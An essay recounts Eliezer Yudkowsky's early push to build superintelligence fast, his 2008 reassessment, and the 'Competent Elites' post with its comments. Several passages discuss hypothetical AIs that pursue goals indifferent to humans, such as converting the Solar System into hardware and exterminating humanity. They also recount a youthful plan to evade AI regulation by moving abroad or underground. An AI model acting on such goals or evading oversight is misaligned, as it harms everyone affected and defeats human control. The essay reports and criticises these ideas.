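# Yudkowsky's "Competent Elites" and his 2008 reassessment of his early views

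## What Yudkowsky believed about AI before 2003

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, published the short autobiographical essay "Competent Elites" on 27 September 2008. In it he reported that the executives, investors and leading scientists he had met were far more capable than he had been led to expect. The essay belongs to a series of posts about his mistakes as a young AI researcher, dated 15 September to early October 2008 and later collected under the title "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human error that he led with the economist Robin Hanson, and were later moved to the forum LessWrong.

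Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded in July 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is best known today for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 2025, the philosopher Émile Torres reported that Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95 per cent. But the Institute began as an effort to build advanced AI quickly. The Coming of Age posts explain his change of mind from memory, years later, and people remember their former opinions poorly. Readers can check his account against the many dated writings he put online when he was young.

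Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than the best human minds. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that AI could reach superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", in which a clever enough AI improves its own design and each new version is better at making further improvements. In his early texts Yudkowsky called the result the Singularity, a word he took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and attributed it to the imminent creation of beings smarter than people. Yudkowsky called such beings Powers, as Vinge had in his fiction.

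"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's later term for an AI built so that its goals are good for people, and for the study of how to build one. In 1996 he did not need the term, because he thought a superintelligence would work out morality on its own.

### The Interim Meaning of Life

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new web pages to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996) described the first page as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible anything smarter than a human would be. He therefore considered it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life" instead: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

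The essay is awkward evidence for what Yudkowsky thought that year, because a commenter under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong post, could find no version older than one updated in 2000, which already mentions the Institute. But Yudkowsky quoted and defended the original on the list within weeks of announcing it, and the defence is more revealing than the announcement. A list member had objected that he seemed far too sure of himself. On 3 December, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky replied with an argument about goals, which addressed why anyone should expect good from a superintelligence that nobody can understand.

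Yudkowsky's argument ran roughly as follows. A mind acts on goals, and most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to fetch a tissue, for example, and fetches the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in wants that evolution or upbringing put there, which nothing justifies. A mind that questions all its goals will notice this and form the idea of a goal that justifies itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life and likened to a First Cause. Since that goal would rest on nothing else, it would be the same for every observer and would bind Powers and humans alike. A Power that had not yet found it would adopt the interim goal of looking for it. He concluded that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill us, and that programmers should avoid anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, since rules imposed from outside could backfire badly. If human lives turned out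 to have no objective meaning, he did not, "ethically speaking", care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

All this depends on whether a self-justifying goal, once found, could override whatever goals the machine started with. Yudkowsky mentioned this condition only in passing and gave no argument for it there. A correspondent attacked an earlier step, objecting that "self-justifying" is an empty word because justification is a relation between two distinct things. Yudkowsky replied on 5 December, in a second message titled *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), that one might as well call "self-referential" empty because reference relates two sentences. That is a fair defence of the term, but it gives no reason to think that any goal is self-justifying, still less that such a goal would favour human beings.

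### The revision of 1998

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list message of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the 1996 essay wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would spare anyone. A Power might take humanity apart for efficiency, even if it did not feel threatened. He accepted this prospect. Humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway, he argued, so "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"?

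Yudkowsky's recommendation did not change with his forecast. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity stayed much the same whether the odds of the dark outcomes were zero or 90 per cent. He saw no reason to put off the choice between Singularity and extinction, since some generation would have to make it eventually.

Yudkowsky (1998) gave part of the reasoning in *Singularity Analysis*, a longer web essay of the same year. He argued that if no goal has any value, then nothing one does matters, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding where to put one's effort. In 2008 he reconstructed a similar argument, which he dated to 1997. The argument is sound for a world in which nothing matters, but it doesn't cover a world where human lives do matter and the superintelligence doesn't care. To dismiss that case he needed, and supplied, the further premise that "questions of morality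 are questions of truth". He thought that a mind would lose its arbitrary goals as it grew smarter, just as it would lose its false beliefs, and that those goals would not return. He put the chance at 85 per cent that there is a point past which this becomes certain, at least for any self-improving AI that humans could design, and thought it nearly certain that the rational goals would prevail in any case.

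Yudkowsky did not claim to know what those goals would be. He thought human survival depended on whether a superintelligence still needed atoms and whether it valued people. If it needed atoms and did not value people, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides, which he said changed monthly, and he admitted that when he called the Powers ethical, he had not had the faintest idea what the word meant. The essay lists sixteen ways in which something like the human world might persist, and the last is that a superintelligence might keep essentially arbitrary goals, even ones its programmers had given it. He graded this "very slightly plausible" and added that trying it would be incredibly dangerous and that nobody must do so.

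Yudkowsky was more guarded about how fast an AI would improve. The philosopher Max More had doubted that a human-level AI would immediately become vastly superhuman, and Yudkowsky thought this the best objection anyone had raised. His answer relates three quantities: the AI's intelligence, its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing) and its power (the amount of computing it has). More intelligence lets the AI write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to *k* further units. If *k* is below one, the gains shrink and add up to 1/(1 − *k*), after which the AI is stuck; if *k* is one or more, the gains do not die out. Yudkowsky called the point at which improvement becomes self-sustaining the Transcend Point. He guessed that an AI would stall early, until it understood its own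 architecture, and then improve rapidly past the human level without stopping there. But he repeatedly granted that More could be right and that an AI might stay at human level for some years, ten at most.

### Racing nanotechnology

By 1999 Yudkowsky had a more practical reason for haste. He was worried about weapons made with nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised as machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule. On 29 August, in *Re: Fears of nanotech* (1999), he told the list that such weapons would be vastly easier to build than shields, and that people would probably build and use them. He thought that trying to suppress a technology only did more damage. He therefore favoured steering towards AI or enhanced human minds, as technologies with a "built-in conscience", even if nobody could know in advance that the conscience would be friendly. He was still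 counting on the machine to have morals, and was now prepared to gamble on what they were. He also still believed that humanity's role in the cosmos was to become or create its successors, as he wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999).

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a book-length document that Yudkowsky revised into 2001, turned this preference into a programme. He first estimated when each technology would arrive at the current pace if none of the others came first: nanotechnology around 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. Nanotechnological weapons would then arrive a decade before AI, and without intervention the future would end "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He therefore set a target of 2010 for superhuman AI, and preferred 2005. He stated that these were deadlines, not the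 most likely dates, though critics have since held them against him. His actual forecasts were for nanotechnology and for AI at its current pace, and no nanotechnological war had occurred by 2010.

The appendix sets out the plan's decision rule, which is ordinary expected value. For each action, the probability of every possible future is multiplied by its value, and the action with the highest total is chosen. In Yudkowsky's illustration, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth 1 and war costs *c*, the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3*c* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*c*, so the second is better if war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. The problem is that the calculation gives the Singularity a single value,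 whether the resulting mind cares for people or destroys them. Yudkowsky had noticed that some kinds of Singularity might be better than others. He considered the suggestion that minds of human origin would turn out nicer than artificial ones, but replied that quarrelling over it would delay both and make war more likely, and that humanity was in no position to be "picky" about which Singularity it got.

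Yudkowsky's plan began with Flare, a programming language he had not finished designing, and Aicore, an open-source framework that programmers would use to add a little intelligence to ordinary business software. The money to be made from this would create an industry. In time the AI would understand code well enough to rewrite its own, and the last stage was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to make itself smarter through repeated redesign. His precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that found and revised its own rules of thumb. He considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind and was encouraged that so little had been tried. Once the seed AI passed human level, he expected it to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days or, at most, a couple of weeks, and then to disable the world's nuclear weapons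 and end death. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start the work.

The plan contains little about whether such a machine would be good. Yudkowsky wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with nearly all the precautions one would want in a real AI, but this was one feature among many, and he had no separate line of research to produce it. He thought the deep questions about the Singularity were engineering questions and should be left to engineers, not voters or governments. If legislators tried to regulate AI, he wanted the project to be ready to fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving abroad or going underground.

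Yudkowsky did not think much better of established experts. He wrote that academic AI was "crippled" by ideologies from its early decades, and though it might contain some geniuses, he was not sure that telling the field about the project would be worth the controversy. He traced the boards of charities back to rich "pseudo-aristocrats" whose use was to charm other pseudo-aristocrats. He felt more warmly about programmers and hoped for money from Silicon Valley millionaires, but he had given up approaching most of the well-known people he needed because they did not welcome approaches from strangers. So before "Competent Elites", he may have formed some of his low opinion of people in high positions without much contact with them.

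When the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note declaring much of the plan obsolete. The Institute did not then intend to work by open source, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that building it might be cheaper than he had thought. By this first large revision after the founding, he had become more confident and less open. He kept the old strategy as a fallback, and the note does not reconsider the deadline or the safety of the result.

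### Friendliness becomes a design problem

In April 2001 the Institute circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and on 15 June it released the finished book-length text. In it, Yudkowsky treated good behaviour as something that designers have to bring about. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. He thought the future of humanity was at stake. He ruled out safeguards that depend on keeping the AI stupid or deceived, because they would fail in the long run as it improved. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

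This is a large change from the message of 1996, in which a Power would reason its way to the right goal and programmers did best to leave it alone. Programmers now had hundreds of pages of goal architecture to get right. Yudkowsky also considered a machine that does harm without malice. A sceptic, he wrote, may imagine an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and that converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do it, exterminating humanity in the process. He answered that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly, so people must already have whatever it takes to make that judgement. An AI that fully understood what people use to make it, he argued, might need no compromises in its design.

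The answer leaves a gap, because an AI could understand what people would call unfriendly and still not care. Yudkowsky meant his proposed architecture to make it care, but his hopes for the architecture still reflected some of his earlier confidence that a well-made mind would find its own way to the good. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy. He offered this as an ideal, before accounting for any trade-offs.

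His politics had not changed either. The table of contents of the 2001 text marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support for Friendly AI with a plus. Relinquishment was the proposal to give up dangerous technologies, which Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had recently made famous. The Institute still planned to build a Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky kept working out how. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), his contribution to a planned volume on AGI, presents a theory of general intelligence as five layers, from code up to deliberation. He broke with this programme at the end of 2002.

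## How the 2008 posts explain his errors

In the Coming of Age posts, Yudkowsky referred to his past selves by year, as Eliezer1996 or Eliezer2001, and treated them rather like case studies. He did not think his younger self had been stupid. Eliezer1998 knew that hypotheses have to be testable and that he must not rationalise, and he was unusually good at finding flaws in other people's arguments. So Yudkowsky had to explain how someone with those habits could spend six years promoting a machine that, as he later saw it, would have wiped out humanity for nothing.

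### Intelligence and the future

His explanation starts with an affective death spiral, a loop in which liking an idea leads someone to believe more good things about it, which makes them like it more. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalled adults telling him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who talked like that did not understand intelligence at all. When he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, intelligence seemed even better than he had thought, and he began to credit it with powers he had no evidence for. He was sure, for instance, that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence.

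Yudkowsky's most important belief here was that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for the old put-down of intelligence. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. Both the objection and his conclusion were overstated. Intelligence helps people who already care about others see what caring requires, but it does not follow that intelligence produces the caring.

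He might have caught this if he had said exactly what he meant by intelligence, but he refused to on principle. He thought AI researchers kept defining intelligence as something easy, such as logical reasoning, then building that and announcing success. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he described this as one of many cases in which someone else's stupidity had pushed him too far the other way. He wrote off academic AI as a dead field and doubted that a mathematics of intelligence existed. The mistake did him some good, because he studied neuroanatomy, cognitive psychology and evolutionary biology instead of rushing to build his first bright idea. But it also gave him an excuse to leave his central terms vague, and he concluded that "informal" can mean "held to low standards".

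Yudkowsky's second early loyalty was to technology. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) Yudkowsky described the moral division he took from the book, with scientists and engineers on the good side and the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination on the bad side. He had believed that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits either wanted applause or hoped to regulate it out of existence. He still had some sympathy for this view in 2008, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He thought his error was to assume that he would be on the good side if he avoided everything the bad side did.

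In 1997 or 1998, by his recollection, Yudkowsky saw other enthusiasts argue that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. They talked of unassailable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. During that debate he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He correctly concluded that he must have been too attached to the benefits to think about extinction. But he kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible and changed only the reason, which was now the race with nanotechnology.

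### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky had already settled his loyalties when he set out to prove that building a superintelligence was right. He reconstructed the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008).

1. Perhaps life has no meaning. In that case every outcome has a utility, or value, of zero.
2. A possibility in which all outcomes score the same cannot favour one action over another, so it drops out of the calculation. One should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even without knowing what it is.
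3. Philosophers have looked for the answer for 2,500 years without agreeing on one. The problem is probably too hard for humans, so they need a superintelligence to solve it.
4. Someone may object that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either that would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case it is not wrong to build the machine.

The fourth step has the same gap as his argument of 1998, since it leaves out a world in which human life matters and the machine destroys it anyway. Some invented numbers show how much this omission can hide. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that life has no meaning, a 3 per cent chance that it has one and the AI pursues it, for a gain of *M*, and a 7 per cent chance that it has one and the AI does not, for a loss of *M*. Not building scores zero throughout. The expected value of building is then

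0.90 × 0 + 0.03*M* − 0.07*M* = −0.04*M*.

The 90 per cent drops out of the comparison, as Yudkowsky said, but building is still a mistake. The decision depends on *q*, the chance that the AI would pursue the meaning of life if there is one. If gain and loss are equal, building is better than not building only when *q* is more than one half. In the example *q* is 0.3, but the young Yudkowsky had in effect set it to 1.

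He gave two reasons for having missed this. One was that he thought of utility as "a sort of stuff", an amount of value in the world, so a meaningless life was one with none of it. But utilities only represent preferences between outcomes, and adding the same number to all of them changes no choice. If every outcome in the first case scored 100 instead of zero, building would be worth 90 − 0.04*M* and not building 90, so the difference would be unchanged. The zero in the argument therefore stood for indifference between outcomes, not an absence of meaning. People are not indifferent to being killed, whatever philosophers may find out about the meaning of life.

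The other was that he thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion, which would bind any mind that worked it out. That is how he got to *q* = 1 without noticing. He had assumed that some argument could move every possible mind, and that such an argument would be what people mean by "right". By 2008 he rejected both assumptions. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, part of the discussion of ethics he published before the autobiographical posts, addresses the fear that some minds might disagree with us even in principle.

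An old objection to all this was that one cannot derive an "ought" from pure logic, since an "ought" only comes from another "ought". The young Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, a cause only comes from another cause, so one could prove that nothing exists. He therefore grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems", probably linked, whose solution might need new physics that human brains use but cannot understand. In 2008 he thought he had only been moving his confusions around. He also thought he could have found the gap in his proof if he had examined it as harshly as his opponents' arguments. Instead, he had asked whether he was *allowed* to believe ideas he liked and whether he was *forced* to believe ideas he disliked.

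### The way out

Yudkowsky's first doubt was a small one. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Under his theory, it would not be especially right to respect anyone's preferences in a meaningless world. But he reasoned that people with such preferences would have a motive to oppose his project and back a different one, and that this conflict would do harm if life does have meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die.

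So he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it found no purpose by itself. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he insisted that his reason for doing this, a perfectionist's wish to fix a minor flaw, was unimportant. He said the work mattered because it made him think about morality in terms a computer could use, and because he got better at this with practice.

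Once Friendly AI existed as a contingency plan, he could doubt his old theory without feeling that the world's future depended on it, and he could admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, then 20 per cent. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he argued that shifting so gradually also kept him from changing course. No single shift was large enough to make him start again, and after each one he repaired the case for going ahead. He kept rehearsing the arguments against banning technologies, and he still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money.

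His mistake was that he never recalculated the plan as he gradually admitted more doubt. Suppose, again for illustration, that he gave the machine an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, with the same gain and loss as before. Building at once is worth 0.8*M* − 0.2*M* = 0.6*M*, which is still better than never building. But if some years of study would raise the chance to 95 per cent, building later is worth 0.9*M*, and building at once is better only if the delay would lose more than 0.3*M*. He thought delay would be that harmful because of the race with nanotechnology, a reason he had adopted to defend a decision he had already made.

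By his account, the old theory finally broke down while he was writing a science-fiction story. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the plot needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explained that having three cases made him look for what they had in common. He called it an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes.

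This helped because the word "goal" had misled him. It suggests an agent that wants things and might come to see that its goals are unworthy, whereas the device in the story has no point of view from which to reconsider anything. Looking at his 1997 design in the same way, Yudkowsky thought it would have turned roughly everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". That is a reasonable guess, since the machine was built to prepare for a purpose that it never finds.

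A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this sort, and that his own was not. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise expected utility. The objection limits how widely the idea applies, but the old theory is still wrong, because it held that *every* superintelligence would be moral, and one possible machine that is powerful and indifferent is enough to refute that. Yudkowsky later made this possibility a standard part of his case, arguing that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that AIs are "not automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to his list of such claims, accepted at least the part about niceness.

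### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky dated the consequence to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had to stop, and to say "I'm not ready to write code". This was embarrassing in a field where people gained respect by having a program, or at least by being ready to start one once somebody paid. He admitted that he shared this attitude.

He explained the long delay by saying he had not felt, "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". By Nature he meant the way the world works, regardless of anyone's intentions. He had known he could die, and always wore a seat belt, but he had treated the future as indestructible. When he accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he still assumed that the Singularity would go well if people lived to see it, and when he took up Friendly AI he did not really imagine failing at it. He had argued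 carefully that pressing on was the best available choice, and he now saw that such a choice could still be fatal.

He concluded from this that a person may think with vague concepts while looking for better ones, but must not build a superintelligence on them, even if they are the person's best guess. Gaps in understanding may hide a danger, and a good reason to hurry does not make it safe to proceed.

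Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments that somebody else would probably finish first, because Yudkowsky's small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg would rather have a first machine that would only *probably* kill everyone than one whose makers had never considered safety. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to an AI later, and that the difficulty of the problem did not depend on how much time anyone had. That is true, but it does not answer Legg's point. Yudkowsky's rule is a good guide to whether to switch on one's own machine, but not to what to do about other people's, and waiting is safe only if nobody else gets there in the meantime. Another commenter, Vladimir, defended Yudkowsky but said that if doom were 99.9 per cent likely anyway, one should use a design with a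 1 per cent chance of success.

Yudkowsky took his idea of an adequate standard from *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) illustrates it with a puzzle. A mathematician with two children volunteers that at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are? The answer is 1/2. The prior chance of two boys is 1/4, and a parent of two boys would always make this remark. The prior chance of one boy and one girl is 1/2, but that parent might just as well have mentioned the girl, so the chance of having one of each and making the remark is also 1/4. The usual answer is 1/3, which treats the three combinations that include a boy as still equally likely after the remark. That relies on an unstated assumption about what the mathematician would say.

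Yudkowsky had given the right answer before he read Jaynes. Reading the book changed his view of probability theory from a useful tool to a set of laws. Jaynes would derive a result in several legitimate ways, then find the exact step where someone else's paradox went wrong. Yudkowsky decided he had to understand Friendly AI that well before he could try to build one and survive. None of his old theories came close to that standard, so he threw them out and took up probability and decision theory.

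### The wrong people to compare himself with

Reading Jaynes also showed Yudkowsky how he had been flattering himself. In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), he described lending Jaynes's book to a friend, Mike Li, who compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, since the oldest vampires in fantasy stories are the most powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and Li said no. Yudkowsky also asked another acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he had ever met anyone naturally much more intelligent than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway.

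Yudkowsky considered three explanations: he might not yet have mastered any subject as Conway had mastered his, they might have different talents, or Conway might be cleverer in every way. He did not try to rule out the last, but he distrusted people who admit that they could be wrong and then carry on as before. He credited himself with humility only where it had changed what he did, such as giving up his theories or writing posts for some younger person who might overtake him.

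"Above-Average AI Scientists", published on 28 September 2008, a day after "Competent Elites", explains why Yudkowsky had needed the correction. At an early conference on AGI, he had lunch with the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, who had better credentials and far more computing power than he did. Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology and learned that the man was a creationist. He realized that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project.

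He attributed the ordinariness of the people in the AGI field to a selection effect. In the early days, first-rate people such as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took on the whole problem because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, he argued, people of that calibre knew and worked on something more tractable, as Peter Norvig did at Google, which left AGI largely to those who underestimated it. The young Yudkowsky had compared himself with the people who remained, and "ended up way too impressed with myself".

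The mechanism is plausible, though the evidence for it is one lunch and his impressions of people at conferences and on their websites. It also applies to Yudkowsky himself, who had entered the field thinking that about $100,000 would be enough to start the work. He made exceptions for researchers who "speak fluent Bayesian", which may be a good test but conveniently favors people who thought about reasoning much as he did. Ranking himself below Jaynes was an improvement on ranking himself above the conference crowd, but he was still comparing himself with other people, when by his own account of late 2002 what matters is whether one is good enough for the problem.

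### What he kept, and how far to trust the account

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought that intelligence was "the lever that lifts worlds", but he now saw it as bound by physics, so a superintelligence could travel faster than light only if the true laws permitted it. He still expected governments to do nothing sensible about Friendly AI, and he had also lost much of his faith in science and private industry. He still meant to build the AI himself. A reader quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, with funding of at least a hundred million dollars a year, but had specialised in AI because too few people cared to pay for the alternative. When a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked how his failures had affected his confidence, he replied that they had kept him from writing any code so far.

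Yudkowsky gave this account from memory. He said that he could not bear to reread his old writings, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A commenter under *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* page dates the final break to 2003. The causes are also uncertain, because he credited both the optimization idea and Jaynes with making him stop but could not remember whether he read Jaynes before or after the day he realised his folly.

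The old texts also show that he was less blind than he remembered. In 2008 he wrote that his younger self had never noticed the assumption that "should" binds every mind, but his 1998 essay had stated a version of it and given it a probability. He also recalled assuming, up to 2000, that progress towards superintelligence held no hint of danger, although he had written in 1998 that it might kill everyone. He had barely considered that it might do so without leaving a greater mind behind. He also connected his decision to drop the open-source plan with his new worry about Friendly AI, whereas his note from 2000 gave practical reasons.

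The central diagnosis has better support. On 29 December 2004, less than four years before the posts, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he would probably not have been so wrong about the benevolence of superintelligences if people had not kept telling him as a child that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He wrote that he had defended himself against that mistake about humans and so set himself up for the opposite mistake about AI. He recalled a time when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him, and he already had the lesson about comparisons, that being the best counts for nothing if one is not adequate. This too is his own memory, so it cannot confirm what anyone said to him as a boy. But he brought it up in an argument about how to present AI to venture capitalists, where he had no need to make a life story consistent.

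## What "Competent Elites" claims and how well the evidence supports it

"Competent Elites" depends less on distant memory than the posts about his youth do. In it, Yudkowsky compared powerful people he had met with what he had previously read about such people, and one of his main examples was only a year old. He had grown up with the idea that executives reach the top of a company through charisma and flattery, though he admitted that this view did not come from experience. His reading had also led him to expect venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, to be "fools in business suits" who could not understand technology and had got their money by seeming reliable to others in suits.

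### The people he met

Steve Jurvetson, of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, was the first to shock Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had heard Eric Drexler compare defences against nanotechnological weapons to the immune system. Drexler argued that living things fight off invaders without the whole community collapsing, so a shield of defensive machines could do the same. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor analogy and queued to say so, but Jurvetson was ahead of him and made the objection better. He pointed out that natural viruses are kept in check by a trade-off between harming their hosts and spreading, and that pandemics grow as people become more connected. A designed weapon need not face that trade-off, so the immune system's record is weak evidence that such a shield would work.

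Later Yudkowsky attended a closed conference where about half the guests were chief executives, mostly of technology companies. He found that they talked quickly and sensibly, grasped hard topics faster than other people, made fewer mistakes and took up suggestions more readily. He thought it "much worse" that they also seemed "happier and more alive".

He had the same experience with scientists. Rodney Brooks, a former director of the MIT AI Lab and chief technology officer of the robot maker iRobot, wanted to build robots that act by complicated reflexes, without modelling the world. Yudkowsky thought this approach dreadful. But when Brooks spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit, he seemed intelligent and original, and Yudkowsky put him at Jurvetson's level or higher. Yudkowsky could not say why, as he remembered no startling idea from the talk and had spoken with Brooks only briefly. The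 researchers at an ordinary AI conference seemed so far below the famous names that he left before it ended.

Yudkowsky drew up a rough ranking from these meetings. He put ordinary scientists at the bottom. Above them he put partners at lesser-known venture capital firms, who could hold an interesting conversation but did not sound very original. The few members of Congress he had met were at about the same level. Chief executives and hedge-fund people ranked higher. He began to hear new ideas regularly at Jurvetson's level, and he placed Jaynes higher still.

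Yudkowsky guessed that executives can do something most people cannot, which he called "functioning without recourse". They have nobody above them to take over if they falter, or even to tell them they are getting it wrong. He also guessed that even an average manager needs a more senior one, and that most people given an executive's responsibilities would "melt and catch fire". He said he had no professional knowledge of the subject.

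Yudkowsky offered two explanations for why the world is so badly run if the people at the top are so able. He thought his unusual sample might be part of the answer, but mainly he thought that a person must pass an "astronomically high threshold" of intelligence, experience and rationality before a blunder becomes surprising. He doubted that Jeff Skilling, the former head of the failed energy company Enron, was world-class smart, but could easily imagine him sparkling in conversation. This is a reasonable view of human error, but it weakens his case. If an executive's failures are weak evidence about ability, so are the successes, which leaves him with how people come across when they talk.

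Yudkowsky treated three claims as one: that people at the top are more capable on average, that the difference is large, and that they are also happier and livelier. They could be more capable on average even if the difference were too small to notice in casual conversation, and capable people are not necessarily happy.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of his sample. Jurvetson was hardly a typical venture capitalist, since he often came to conferences for enthusiasts of future technology. The closed gathering was "incredibly cherry-picked", because its organisers were the sort of people who would invite him. He never had to do business with executives he had not chosen, and at gatherings he talked to the interesting ones. He had never been to anything as elite as the World Economic Forum, and did not know whether people there were livelier still or whether "the curve turns and starts heading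 downward". He accepted that he might have seen only a tiny corner of the elite, but was still "pretty sure" that there was more talent at the top than most people would admit in writing.

### Whether sparkle is evidence

Some readers had formed the same impression. A former congressional intern was amazed that everyone there was well above the median in intelligence. Another reader, Christopher, doubted there was any error to correct, and asked whether many educated people think that hedge-fund managers and the heads of sizeable companies are no brighter than average. Yudkowsky replied that journalists do not portray them as stupid but fail to emphasise their intelligence. He had expected a much angrier response, and conceded that perhaps "this was all known to everyone except me".

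Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying almost entirely on an intuitive sense of who seemed smart, fast and "sparkly". People at the top are good at impressing one another, and Hanson wanted to know whether they are also more productive, which requires some other measure. A commenter argued that companies pick chief executives who can *appear* smart, because their main jobs include charming and inspiring people. The commenter added that most of them might look less impressive if Yudkowsky judged them only by what they had personally written or accomplished, as he judged Jaynes by his book.

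A commenter whom another reader identified as Michael Vassar attributed Yudkowsky's impression of the guests to the halo effect, the tendency to credit people who are impressive in one way with other good qualities. The commenter suspected that the guests were also unusually good-looking. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the men at the closed gathering were noticeably taller than average, and that unless height goes with intelligence, something besides competence must be a factor.

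Other readers suggested that the sparkle could result from success and high status, since approval makes people confident and confidence wins more approval. This most weakens the claim about happiness, because people with money and admirers have good reason to be cheerful. One reader noted that survivorship could also create the impression of sparkle, because Yudkowsky would not have met the hedge-fund managers who had failed.

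The setting in which Yudkowsky met venture capitalists may also have affected his impression of them. A reader pointed out that the investor and essayist Paul Graham had a much lower opinion of them. Yudkowsky said that Graham was one of his sources and that he was surprised to have seen nothing of what Graham described. He joked that they might turn evil when the negotiations start. Another reader made the same point seriously, saying that Graham was writing about investors' dealings with entrepreneurs, whereas Yudkowsky had met them at conferences.

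"Competent Elites" appeared twelve days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and one commenter found it an odd time to praise elites when clever financiers had just "screwed up big time". Yudkowsky's answer about blunders already covered this case, but readers offered more specific explanations. One reader, Grant, thought that clever people become attached to their own theories and are good at talking others into them. Another compared large corporations with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, whose senior officials might have impressed a visitor just as much. This reader argued that nobody is clever enough to run an organisation well from the top, because the information has passed through too many subordinates on the way up.

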